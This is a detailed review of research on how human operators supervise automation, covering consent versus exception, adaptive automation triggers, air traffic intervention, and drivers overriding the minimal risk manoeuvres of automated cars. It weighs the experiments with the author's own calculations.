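Heath Ruff and colleagues (2002) had compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception more directly. Their participants supervised up to four simulated unmanned aircraft with decision aids that were either 100% or 95% correct. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, but Ruff's group found no difference in a second experiment in 2004. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared consent with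 exception on an unmanned aircraft simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and a human factors group as participants. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness.

A simple calculation shows why there may be no general winner. Suppose that the automation's proposal is right with probability a, that carrying out a wrong proposal costs W, and that failing to carry out a right one costs R. If the operator does not answer, the expected cost is (1 − a)W under management by exception and aR under management by consent. Consent is therefore better when

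W / R > a / (1 − a)

If an aid is always correct, silence does no harm under management by exception, so management by consent can't do better. If the aid is correct 95% of the time, consent is better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a right one. For a weapon, the ratio could easily be higher than that. In collision avoidance, missing a right action is the worse error. If failing to climb is 100 times worse than climbing unnecessarily, exception is better as long as more than about 1% of advisories are right. In the scoring system for the four armed aircraft, the two errors counted about equally, so automatic firing would improve the score whenever more than half of the planned strikes were valid.

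The calculation assumes that operators miss equally many requests in both modes. They may well miss more under management by exception, because nothing stops when they fail to answer. Suppose the aid is 95% correct and a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a missed one. Exception is better if operators miss requests at the same rate in both modes. But if they miss 10% under exception and only 4% under consent, the expected harm per request, taking R as 1, is 0.050 under exception and 0.038 under consent, so consent is better. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in the operator's behaviour can reverse the ranking.

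The experiments also differ in what they automated. Cummings and Mitchell criticise Ruff's group for not distinguishing between flying the aircraft, navigating and managing the mission, which makes it hard to tell which kind of automation helped. Their own comparison has a similar problem. They treat their active level as the closest equivalent of management by consent, and note that it did worst in their experiment although consent had done best in Ruff's. But the active level suggested changes to the schedule and left the operator to arm and fire by hand, so it never asked for approval to fire. Its poor results came mainly from participants who kept trying to rearrange the schedule, and are weak evidence on whether a weapon should wait for approval.

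A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same task, the same proposals and the same time to answer, and change only what happens at the deadline. It would also need a fair number of wrong proposals and many more than three people per condition. Neither Reynolds nor Ruff's second study found a difference between the two modes, but this is evidence that the modes are equally good only if those experiments could have detected a realistic difference.

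### When approval fails

The calculation above covers only unanswered requests, not cases where an operator answers in time but approves a bad proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots detect problems in what they are about to approve. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a conflict. Either the clearance contained incompatible goals, or the automated flight systems carried out a sound clearance inappropriately.

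The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and did not stop the automation, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the clearance. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the systems and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

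Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why an extra action is hard to notice. Pilots in highly automated cockpits now check specific indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, instead of scanning all their instruments in a general pattern. They can notice when the automation fails to do something, because the expected indication is missing, but they are less likely to notice when it does something in addition to what they expected, because they have no reason to look for it.

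Olson gives the example of changing the landing runway. When a pilot enters a new runway, some flight management computers also delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach, because those may no longer apply. The pilot sees the new runway on the display, but may approve the change without realising that it also removes the restrictions, which are a safeguard.

Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The flight management computer also shows only a small part of its data at a time, so the pilot has to know that something needs checking and remember which page it is on.

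This failure differs from clicking Accept out of habit, because the pilots in these studies may have been paying attention and may have had good reasons to approve what they thought the automation would do. A request such as "Descend to 8,000 feet?" states the goal, but the danger may be that a speed or altitude restriction disappears along the way. Listing everything that an approval will change would probably help more than making the approval button harder to press.

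Time pressure weakens management by consent and management by exception in similar ways. A pilot with too little time to find a flaw may approve it under management by consent or fail to veto it under management by exception.

### When to interrupt

In the cases so far, the system prompted the operator to decide. A supervisor who manages by exception may instead have to decide when to step into a process that is running by itself. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Under proposals from the 1990s known as free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong.

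No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents that could occur in it. They invited four experienced controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot to resolve them together, using mock handbooks based on the proposed rules. In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic crossed, and one aircraft that had just reported starting to climb signalled that its radio had failed. Its altitude reporting had failed too. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

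The participants first considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that the controller would suddenly be responsible for a whole wave of traffic, which one called "a mad scramble". They then considered asking every pilot to announce any manoeuvre in advance, but this would flood a busy controller with messages. Controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which could make matters worse. A general warning would be little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

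Dekker and Woods identify three linked decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take away from their pilots. An early intervention has to be broad, because the controller does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect. It disrupts traffic, adds to the controller's work and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. By waiting, the controller learns which aircraft are in danger, but the situation may get worse, and by the time the controller is sure that help is necessary, it may be too late. A late intervention therefore has to be narrow and forceful, with detailed instructions to a few aircraft and little time to give them.

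Experience may not solve this. After a close call, controllers are likely to start intervening earlier. But when they intervene early, they cannot tell whether they needed to, since the aircraft might have stayed apart anyway. They may then conclude that they are intervening too often and wait longer, until the next close call.

An alarm does not remove the dilemma either, because someone still has to choose the threshold. An early alarm will often report conflicts that the pilots are already resolving, while a late one leaves the controller to take over in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods also argue that a fixed threshold measures the wrong thing, because two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly but need a controller only if their pilots are not handling it well. To decide whether to step in, the controller has to assess the pilots as much as the distances between aircraft.

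Dekker and Woods suggest that the automation should report continuously on how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can ask questions and step in gradually. They cite automated steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors could not see what the control system was doing to correct a fault. The supervisors did not know whether their own action would interfere with the correction, so they often let the fault grow.

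The evidence from the free-flight study is qualitative. The participants worked as a group around a static picture of a radar screen, and the study did not measure how often anyone intervened too late. Real controllers would have had a moving display and could have watched the silent aircraft's next move, if their radar still showed it. But the six participants failed to agree on a solution even with their combined expertise and no time limit. They left the pilots alone because, after a long discussion, they had found no intervention that seemed better, so their inaction was neither consent nor inattention.

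### What pilots prefer

The 206 airline pilots surveyed strongly preferred management by consent over both management by exception and full automation. They most often gave control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

Preferring exception under time pressure makes sense if the main danger is that nothing happens in time, but short deadlines also leave pilots less time to veto a mistake. The survey's conditions can also conflict. An imminent collision combines extreme time pressure, which favours exception, with a highly critical task, which favours consent. Kenny and Fern tested this combination, and time pressure seems the better guide there, because refusing to let the aircraft act would leave it on a collision course.

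About 78% of the surveyed pilots said that automation had surprised them. Many also found it too easy or too difficult to override, and some reported both problems. Such experiences give pilots good reason to want automation to get their consent before it acts. But the Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment could refuse the automation's actions and still allowed some that they had not expected.

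## Automation that takes over when performance drops

When an operator's performance drops, adaptive automation can take over more of the work until the operator recovers. Returning the work to the operator matters as much as taking it over, because long reliance on automation can make people complacent.

### How the software scores an operator

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied this with a simulation in which one person supervises several unmanned aircraft. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes software that scores the operator on five kinds of task: analysing images, assigning images to aircraft, changing routes, checking the aircraft's systems and spotting a red aircraft. The researchers used pilot studies to set a three-second range of expected completion times for each kind, such as 10 to 13 seconds for analysing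 an image and 33 to 36 seconds for changing a route. The level of automation changes only for image analysis, which has three levels.

A simple rule of this kind keeps a running score S, which starts at zero, and has separate limits R for raising the level and D for lowering it:

1. When the operator finishes a task, score it +1 if it took longer than the expected range, −1 if it took less and 0 if it fell within the range.
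2. Multiply the result by the task's weight and add it to S.
3. If S reaches R, raise the automation by one level, unless it is already at the top, and reset S to zero.
4. If S falls to −D, lower the automation by one level, unless it is already at the bottom, and reset S to zero.
5. Score the next task in the same way.

If R is 3 and every weight is 1, the automation takes on more of the image task once slow answers outnumber fast ones by three. Resetting the score after each change is only one option, but a gap between the two limits is important. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) warn in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, that with a single set point, the automation would change every few seconds if performance drifted above and below that point that often.

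The rule does not count missed requests, because Miller's software scores a task only when the operator completes it. Many participants in the laboratory's earlier experiments admitted ignoring the image task, which had the highest priority, because it was demanding. They concentrated on easier tasks that often needed a single click. Their quick clicks kept the level of automation low, so they got no extra help with the task they were neglecting. A system with response windows could avoid this by scoring a missed request as a slow answer when the window closes.

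Miller tried to solve the problem by weighting the tasks. If a slow image counts five times as much as a quick click, for example, it takes five clicks to cancel it out. In an experiment with 32 people, one group's tasks were weighted by priority and the other's were weighted equally. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the automation's actions surprised people in the priority-weighted group less. Weights alone cannot help with an image that the operator never opens.

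### The drift towards high automation

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the laboratory's experiments. The first on this subject compared adaptive automation of the image task with a fixed level of automation. Participants did better on the image task with adaptive automation, preferred it and felt that it reduced their workload. They also did better on other tasks, although O'Hara and Higgins note that not all of those differences were statistically significant.

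But the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it, and participants tended to stay at high levels, which defeats much of the purpose of adjusting the level. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, participants seemed to become complacent at a higher level and missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes.

Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation improved participants' performance at the high level, which made it harder to meet the criterion for lowering the level. Good performance should lower the level, but their explanation makes sense if the software set a higher standard at high automation, for example by comparing participants with the average for people who had the same help. The automation would already have raised that average, so participants would have had to perform even better to lower the level.

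The number of changes alone is weak evidence of a drift. With three levels, increases can outnumber decreases by at most two in any one trial, however long the operator stays at the top level. The time spent at each level is a better measure.

The next experiment made it easier to lower the automation level than to raise it. This helped keep participants at lower levels, and they were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with a fixed level. They also rated their workload lower and their situation awareness higher, but trusted the fixed automation more. According to O'Hara and Higgins, none of these rating differences was significant.

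Making it easier to lower the level of automation probably has a drawback, because the level then changes more often. Suppose that an operator typically alternates between 5 minutes at the lower of two levels and 10 minutes at the higher one, and so spends two-thirds of the time at high automation. If a more generous limit cuts the 10 minutes to 5, that share falls to half, but the level changes every 5 minutes on average instead of every 7.5. In another experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, switching between levels made performance worse when participants were already busy, which is when a rule of this kind is most likely to switch.

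Raising the level of automation can also change what happens when the operator does not respond. In one of the laboratory's later experiments, the software needed the operator's consent at the medium level of the image task, but at the highest level it acted unless the operator vetoed the action. If an operator ignored requests at both levels, results on the image task would improve at the highest level because the software would deal with the images anyway, even though the operator had not improved. To decide when to return the task to the operator, a designer therefore needs to measure the operator separately from the automation.

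### Does the timing of the help matter?

Comparing adaptive automation with a fixed level of automation doesn't show why adaptation helps. It may give people help when they need it, or any change of level may make them more alert, whether or not they need help.

*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of changing the automation level of an image task, using 24 participants. In one group, the level depended on performance. In the other, it changed with time, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

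This result is consistent with the idea that change itself produced the earlier benefit, but does not prove it. If the groups were equal in size, each had 12 people. An experiment that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The performance-based group also had significantly more changes of level, which may have distracted participants and offset any benefit from well-timed help. Neither group worked at a fixed level, so the experiment could not show whether either kind of change improved performance.

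Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design as the next step. Each participant in the adaptive group would have a partner who received the same changes in automation at the same times, regardless of the partner's own performance. The two groups would then have the same number of changes and the same time at each level, and would differ only in whether the help came when participants needed it.

O'Hara and Higgins describe a similar experiment with a different trigger. Students had to keep a moving target aligned, and the automation took over when their brain waves indicated a high workload. They performed better and reported a lower workload than both their yoked partners and a third group that received help at random. This is the best evidence that timing matters, but it comes from a single simple task and a trigger based on brain activity. It therefore doesn't show whether using scores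 based on completion times would trigger the automation at the right moments.

### An aid that almost everyone received

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, reported some of the largest benefits. Sixteen people supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets, dealt with obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to press the space bar whenever an icon moved on the map, which tested their awareness of the situation.

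The automated aid identified the aircraft's targets. In the static condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway through only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon movements up to then. In the manual condition, it never came on.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
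| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were clearly better than none. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static automation for noticing icon movements and for workload, but not for the questions. The paper reports the improvement in noticing icon movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The averages in the table give about 35%, or 15 percentage points.

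Adaptation seems unlikely to have caused this difference. Under high load, every participant fell below the threshold and received the aid. Under low load, three participants went without it the first time and one the second time. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants therefore received the same aid at the same moment as in the static condition. In the other four, they received less help. Excluding the people who had gone without the aid did not change the results. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to adaptive automation's sensitivity to individual performance, but the two conditions barely differed in that respect. The experiment is good evidence that the aid helps, but poor evidence that triggering it by individual performance adds to the benefit.

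Four icon movements are also too few to judge anyone reliably. If the chance of noticing each movement is independent of the others, a person who notices half of them on average will notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time, and so receive the aid. A person who notices only a quarter on average will still notice two or more about 26% of the time and not receive it. Using a longer record would reduce these errors but delay help for a struggling operator.

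The same problem affects the claim that adaptive automation evens out differences between people. In the first low-load mission, the 13 participants who received the aid caught up with the three who did not. The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat without the aid, because the three were selected for noticing many movements in the first half, and a group selected this way tends to include people whose good results were partly luck and are unlikely to last.

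### Who starts the transfer

The operator can also decide when to hand over a task. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared this with transfers started by the computer in two experiments for NASA. In the first, 17 students kept two water reservoirs at safe levels while they watched four gauges and reset a coloured bar. Only the gauges could be automated. Participants either switched the automation on and off themselves, or the computer switched it on when their performance fell below a threshold. When the computer switched it on, either the participant or the computer returned the gauges to manual control.

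| Who switched the automation on / off | Display updates with the gauges automated | Critical gauge readings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 18.7 | 86% |
| Computer / human | 52.9 | 92.5% |
| Computer / computer | 30.1 | 86.9% |

Performance on the main task, controlling the reservoirs, did not differ significantly between the methods. Performance on the gauges was best when the computer turned the automation on and the human had to turn it off, mainly because people left it on. Automation use can therefore also be high when the thresholds are sound, because the operator sees no reason to take a task back.

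Participants who controlled every transfer scored the most points, but the scoring encouraged them to avoid automation. They earned 20 points for each critical gauge reading they reset and nothing when the computer reset it, and they knew they could earn more by keeping the gauges under manual control. In the comparison with the largest gap, they averaged 1,714 points, against 1,367 for the comparison group. When Montgomery also credited the automated resets, the averages were 1,872 and 1,869. Participants who controlled every transfer also pressed the gauge keys by mistake less often while the automation was on, a sign that they were less confused about the current mode.

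Detection also depended on which tasks the computer assessed. When the computer started the transfers, participants caught 93.7% of critical readings if it assessed their performance on both the reservoirs and the other tasks, and 85.7% if it assessed the reservoirs alone. People under pressure can protect their main task by neglecting another one, so performance on the main task may not visibly drop until quite late. The computer also used the automation about twice as much when it assessed all the tasks, which probably explains much of the improvement.

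The second experiment, with 18 students, added a compromise in which the computer signalled when to switch and the participant pressed the key. If the participant did nothing, the mode display changed colour step by step from white to red. This is management by consent for the transfer itself. Participants used the automation less than when the computer switched it on automatically (39.4 updates against 62.8), and caught fewer critical readings (89.5% against 95.1%). Operators who are too busy to watch the gauges may also be too busy to respond to the signal.

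Montgomery also tested a delayed trigger, which waited until performance had continued to worsen for two updates after crossing the threshold. It reduced the use of automation from 57.3 updates to 45.0, while the share of critical readings caught fell only from 93.1% to 91.5%. In some conditions the reservoirs also needed fewer emergency resets. A short delay therefore seems to avoid unnecessary transfers with few drawbacks, at least where a few more seconds of poor performance do little harm.

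The Air Force laboratory compared its performance-based rule with a version that let operators change the level of automation for the image task at any time. According to Ruff and Calhoun, operators who chose the level themselves were slightly better at detecting unexpected changes, perhaps because choosing kept them involved. They also took slightly longer over the images, which may be because they had to manage the automation. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, which let them veto the automation's actions, while less extraverted participants chose the medium level, which required their consent. If real operators behave the same way, supervision of the same system could differ considerably depending on who is on duty.

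A system can also allow both kinds of transfer. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment with a simulated robot arm in which either the operator or a drop in performance could change the level of automation, and the operator could override the machine's changes. This combination generally gave better performance and a lower workload than the other arrangements, and participants liked it best. When they had to choose between the two triggers, they preferred their own commands, because the machine's changes were sometimes unexpected and confused them. An advantage of the combination is that the machine can still act when the operator is too overloaded to ask for help.

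### Triggers that look for the cause

A low score is not enough to determine why an operator is performing badly. An overloaded operator needs more automation, but one who has lost interest may need less. Montgomery cites a 1996 flight simulation in which participants became better at detecting errors when the software briefly returned an automated engine-monitoring task to them. A rule that adds automation whenever performance drops would have kept that task automated.

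*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* uses a computer model of human thinking to forecast how a change in workload would affect a person's performance before the software makes that change. The model could help predict, for example, whether someone who is doing badly would improve with one fewer task, or whether someone who is doing well could take on another.

Physiological triggers are meant to measure the operator's condition directly. In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, people supervised four simulated aircraft while software monitored their brain, heart and eye activity. When these signals suggested overload, the software slowed the task down and made information easier to reach. Performance improved by 50% compared with people who received no help, so the benefit may have come from the help itself rather than from the physiological trigger. Bodily signals also respond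 to emotion and speech as well as workload, and they can change quickly, so a designer would need to smooth them to avoid rapid switching.

Eye movements can help predict an operator's mistake before it happens. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) used a model that predicts whether an operator will fail to steer an unmanned aircraft away from a hazard. The prediction was based on how long the operator took to look at the aircraft and the hazard, how often the operator looked at irrelevant objects, and how much time remained. The software updated the prediction every half-second and made the hazard flash if the predicted risk was high enough. Participants made fewer errors with this cue than when a random hazard flashed instead.

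Gartenberg and colleagues also compared the cue with an earlier one that responded only to the event and ignored eye movements. As the researchers had expected, operators made more memory and planning errors with the early cue and more perception errors with the later one. An early cue gives people time to look at the hazard, decide to do something else first and forget to come back, while people who receive a late cue may not see the hazard in time. Both cues left the steering to the operator. With a fallback, the aircraft could also avoid the hazard by itself if the operator had not responded to the cue by the last safe moment.

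## What operators do during the fallback and after it

An operator who misses a request is usually still present when the automation acts. The driver of an automated car can see the road, can reach the steering wheel and pedals, and may dislike what the car is doing. Whether the fallback reduces risk therefore depends partly on what the driver does during it and on how well the driver takes the task back afterwards.

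### From the take-over request to a standstill

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the timetable for cars that keep their lane automatically, roughly SAE Level 3. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, describes the version amended in 2023, which allows speeds of up to 130 km/h instead of the original 60:

1. The car issues a take-over request.
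2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, 10 seconds after the request at the earliest, or sooner after a severe failure.
4. It brakes at no more than 4 m/s² until it stands still, in its own lane or, if that involves less risk, after a lane change.

Karakaya calculates that the sequence takes about 14 seconds at 60 km/h and 19 seconds at 130 km/h. If the car holds its speed until it brakes, it covers about 200 metres at the lower speed and 520 metres at the higher. When a collision is imminent, there is too little room for this sequence, so the car performs a separate emergency manoeuvre with harder braking.

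The driver can cancel the minimal risk manoeuvre by steering with enough force for long enough, by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating, or by holding the wheel while visibly paying attention to the road. The car may ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. This is management by exception, and the driver can normally veto the manoeuvre until the car has stopped. Other documents set different limits on overriding. SAE's classification lets the designer of a Level 4 car lock the driver out to reduce the risk of a crash, while a framework from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute requires that drivers can always override continuous automation.

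The car can slow down and keep driving instead of going straight from full speed to a standstill. Karakaya describes a 2019 white paper by eleven companies, including Audi, BMW and Intel, that treats reduced operation as a safer state in its own right. Its example is a motorway system that can slow from 130 to 80 km/h and continue driving. This intermediate state would also give a driver who is slow to respond more time to do so.

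Drivers who know that their car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre may be less ready to take over. In a simulator experiment by Ichinose and colleagues (2022), which Karakaya reviews, every driver took over within the 10 seconds allowed, but 3 of the 14 who knew about the manoeuvre then crashed, compared with 1 of the 14 who did not. The groups are too small to establish an effect, though the result resembles that of the pedestrian experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which some drivers waited for a request that never came.

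### What drivers want the car to do

Karakaya ran four studies of the minimal risk manoeuvre, starting with a survey on whether drivers agree with it. In the survey, 49 people watched videos of an automated car approaching a broken-down vehicle on a three-lane motorway. They saw 14 manoeuvres in five scenarios, with the car stopping in its lane, moving left or moving right. Participants rated the risk of each manoeuvre, chose the safest one in each scenario and said where the car should finally stop.

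When the car was in the right-hand lane, the slow lane in Germany, 51% of respondents thought moving left was safest, 37% chose stopping on the hard shoulder and 12% chose stopping in the lane. But when asked where the car should end up, 59% chose the hard shoulder. These answers are compatible if the car first passes the obstacle and then pulls over. They are harder to reconcile with the finding that 57% said they would take over after the first manoeuvre, because many of those drivers would presumably keep going.

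The videos may exaggerate participants' dislike of stopping, because the car braked at about 0.8 g whenever it stopped, roughly twice the limit in Regulation 157, but kept a constant speed when it changed to the left lane. Participants preferred to drive round the obstacle, but they did not regard a stop as especially dangerous. On a risk scale from 1 to 5, those in the right-lane scenario gave the move to the left an average of 2.6 and both kinds of stop about 3.0.

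### Drivers who intervene when the car needs no help

The next study tested whether this disagreement leads drivers to interfere, and whether restricting their controls helps. Fifty-six people sat in a moving simulator and worked on a tablet while the car drove itself at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane. Twice in 25 minutes, a broken-down vehicle appeared 200 metres ahead, about 9 seconds away. Two beeps and a voice announced either a stop in the lane or a move to the right, and after about 3 seconds the car began the manoeuvre. The car could complete either manoeuvre without help, and participants had already experienced an automatic stop in a training drive.

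Half the participants could switch off the automation by braking, accelerating or pressing a button. For the other half, the pedals did nothing and the automation stayed on, but these participants could still turn the steering wheel against strong resistance.

| | Controls active | Pedals disabled, steering stiff |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 28 | 28 |
| Intervened during the stop in the lane | 14 | 11 |
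| Intervened during the move to the shoulder | 13 | 10 |
| Intervened at least once | 20 (71%) | 16 (57%) |
| Crashes | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

Of the 56 drivers, 36 (64%) intervened at least once, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Nobody hit the broken-down vehicle. Nearly everyone who intervened steered left into the middle lane, where other cars were approaching from behind at 108 km/h, and all four crashes were with those cars. There would have been no crashes if the drivers had not intervened.

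The table does not show that restricting the controls makes crashes more likely. If both groups had the same risk and four different drivers crashed, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one to three about 61% of the time. Restricting the controls could plausibly increase the risk, however, because a driver who can steer into the next lane but cannot brake or accelerate has few ways to avoid the traffic there. Karakaya concludes that a designer who wants to block the driver must disconnect the steering as well as the pedals, which requires a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The experiment provides little evidence about how such a complete block would perform.

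Two-thirds of the reasons drivers gave for intervening were disagreements with the car's choice of manoeuvre. Of the reasons for not intervening, about 32% were that the tablet task was too distracting, and 28% that there was not enough time to decide. Many drivers therefore let the car act without having accepted its plan, so their inaction, like an operator's failure to use a veto, is not clear evidence of agreement. A more alert group might have intervened more often.

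Locking operators out of the controls completely has its own problems. In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) interviewed 16 drivers after a simulated car had done this. On their third drive, while they were absorbed in a tablet game, the car told them they were inattentive and a safe stop would begin in 5 seconds. It then disabled the controls, changed lanes and stopped on the hard shoulder. Nobody had told the drivers it could do this.

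Several drivers described surprise, panic or anger. Some objected that they had been ready to drive and could not correct the car's assessment. One expected to regain control by pressing a pedal, as with cruise control, and also gripped the wheel, believing that the car monitored attention through the driver's hands. Once they understood why the car had stopped, most accepted that stopping was probably the safest option. Cortez and colleagues report what drivers felt and said, but not how many tried to use the controls. An explanation beforehand might have prevented much of the anger, since the drivers in the blocking experiment at least knew what the car would do.

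### A display that recommends an action

If designers cannot lock drivers out, they can try to guide drivers towards safer interventions. Karakaya's third study gave 36 people two versions of a display that projected information onto the view of the road. Both marked the obstacle and used blue arrows to show the car's planned path to the hard shoulder. One also recommended what to do if the driver chose to take over, marking the lane to use with a green strip and an occupied lane with a red line.

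Each driver met two obstacles with each display. The announcement came 11 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle, and the automatic manoeuvre began 6.5 seconds later. In one situation the middle lane was free, and in the other it held a line of seven cars travelling at about 120 km/h, the first of them 16.5 metres behind.

Drivers intervened at least once in 52 of the 71 usable drives, or 73%. The recommendations did not reduce this share, and they were hardly likely to when the middle lane was free, because there the display recommended overtaking. When the middle lane was occupied, they changed what drivers did:

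| Middle lane occupied | Basic display | Display with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 35 | 36 |
| Interventions | 10 | 14 |
| Passed the obstacle on the left | 7 | 3 |
| Passed it on the right, along the shoulder | 2 | 4 |
| Stopped on the shoulder | 1 | 7 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |

The share of intervening drivers who went left fell from 70% to 21%, a large change but one based on 24 interventions. Most of the drivers who went left braked, let the line of cars go by and then pulled out, so going left was not always reckless. One driver with each display cut in between the cars and crashed. Seven drivers took over to stop on the shoulder, which the car was about to do anyway.

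Problems occurred in 6 of 32 interventions with the basic display and 4 of 39 with the recommendations. These were overshoots into another lane or onto the grass, and an intervention that came after the automatic manoeuvre had started. The lower rate with the recommendations is encouraging but weak evidence of greater safety. Drivers also rated their workload slightly lower with the recommendations, at 22 out of 100 instead of 26.

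### What the surrounding traffic can cope with

A car that stops safely for its own occupants may endanger the people behind it. In the last of the four studies, 35 people drove manually on a simulated motorway and encountered automated cars that had met an obstacle. These cars stopped in their lane, stopped on the shoulder, or swerved left as a driver who intervened typically would. Participants were either behind the automated car or in the next lane.

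People react differently to traffic, so Karakaya first had each participant deal with one easy and one critical situation. The two results provided a scale for judging that participant's later encounters. Participants coped best with the stop on the shoulder, next best with the swerve and worst with the stop in the lane, whichever lane they were in.

The result complicates the view that drivers should not intervene. Stopping in its own lane is the simplest manoeuvre for the car, and Regulation 157 allows it, but other people found it the hardest to handle. Drivers who prefer to go round the obstacle may be right that stopping would cause problems for the traffic behind, but they often misjudge the traffic beside them.

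Karakaya combines the four studies in a "transition protocol" for motorways, which makes the driver's authority depend on the traffic:

- If the lane to the left is free, the car recommends overtaking and gives the driver at least 5 seconds to take over. After that it begins its own manoeuvre and blocks the driver's input if it can.
- If the lane to the left is occupied, the car does not invite the driver to take over. It blocks the driver's input and stops, preferably on the shoulder. If it cannot block the input, it shows which lane is occupied and recommends a safer action.

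This seems sensible, because the same intervention is fairly safe in one case and dangerous in the other. The 5-second limit is less convincing. Karakaya chose it because it is near the upper end of the confidence interval for intervention times in the display experiment. That interval, 3.84 to 4.48 seconds with the middle lane free, describes the uncertainty of the average, not how much individual drivers varied. It implies that individual times had a standard deviation of about 1.1 seconds. If they were roughly normally distributed, more than a fifth of the drivers who intervened would have needed longer than 5 seconds. Those drivers would reach for the controls just as the car locked them or began to steer the other way.

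### Why intervention rates differ so much

In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a test-track study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford, participants almost never intervened. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, sat in a car that appeared to drive itself while an experimenter steered from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a closed track, where a car ahead suddenly revealed a cardboard box in the lane and the test car braked or swerved at about 0.3 g to avoid it.

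Of the 34 people with usable video, two intervened, one during the braking manoeuvre and one during the swerve, and both did so safely. Another nine reached for the steering wheel but left the automation on. Few intervened even though 22 of the 34 had their eyes on the road just before the manoeuvre began.

*Do you trust me?* also cites a simulator study by Becker and colleagues (2022), in which an automated car braked hard because another vehicle cut in. Drivers intervened in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases, sometimes causing a collision.

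The headline figures are not directly comparable. The drivers on the track experienced one manoeuvre each, while Karakaya's 64% and 73% count anyone who intervened in at least one of two. Counting each manoeuvre separately brings the simulator figures down:

| Study | What the car did | Time to the hazard | Share of manoeuvres with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karakaya, restricted controls | Stopped in its lane or on the shoulder | 9 s | 43% |
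| Karakaya, recommendations | Stopped on the shoulder | 11 s | 50% |
| Becker and colleagues | Braked for a car cutting in | 0.05 to 0.31 s | 15.7% to 25.5% |
| *Do you trust me?* | Braked or swerved on a test track | About 4 s | 6% |

The first two rows give the time at the announcement, and the other rows give the time when the manoeuvre began. For the test track, the table uses the stated distance of 78 metres and speed of 20 metres per second. The paper gives 1.5 seconds, which does not fit those figures.

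With only 34 drivers, the true rate on the track could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. This range includes the lower end of Becker's results but is still far below both of Karakaya's.

*Do you trust me?* suggests that drivers intervene less when a manoeuvre is less critical. This could explain the difference between the results from the track and from Becker's near-collisions, but not Karakaya's results, because Karakaya's drivers had the most time and intervened the most.

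Having time may itself encourage drivers to intervene. In the blocking experiment, they first acted an average of about 6 seconds after the announcement began. The swerve on the test track was over in 5 seconds, and nothing in the procedure announced it. Karakaya also describes an experiment by Feierle and colleagues (2020) in simulated city traffic. The car gave only 0.7 seconds' notice before braking at 10 m/s², and nobody intervened. When the same researchers announced a predictable limit with three successive warnings, everyone took over by the second. An announcement gives a driver the opportunity and a reason to act, even if it is only meant to explain what the car will do.

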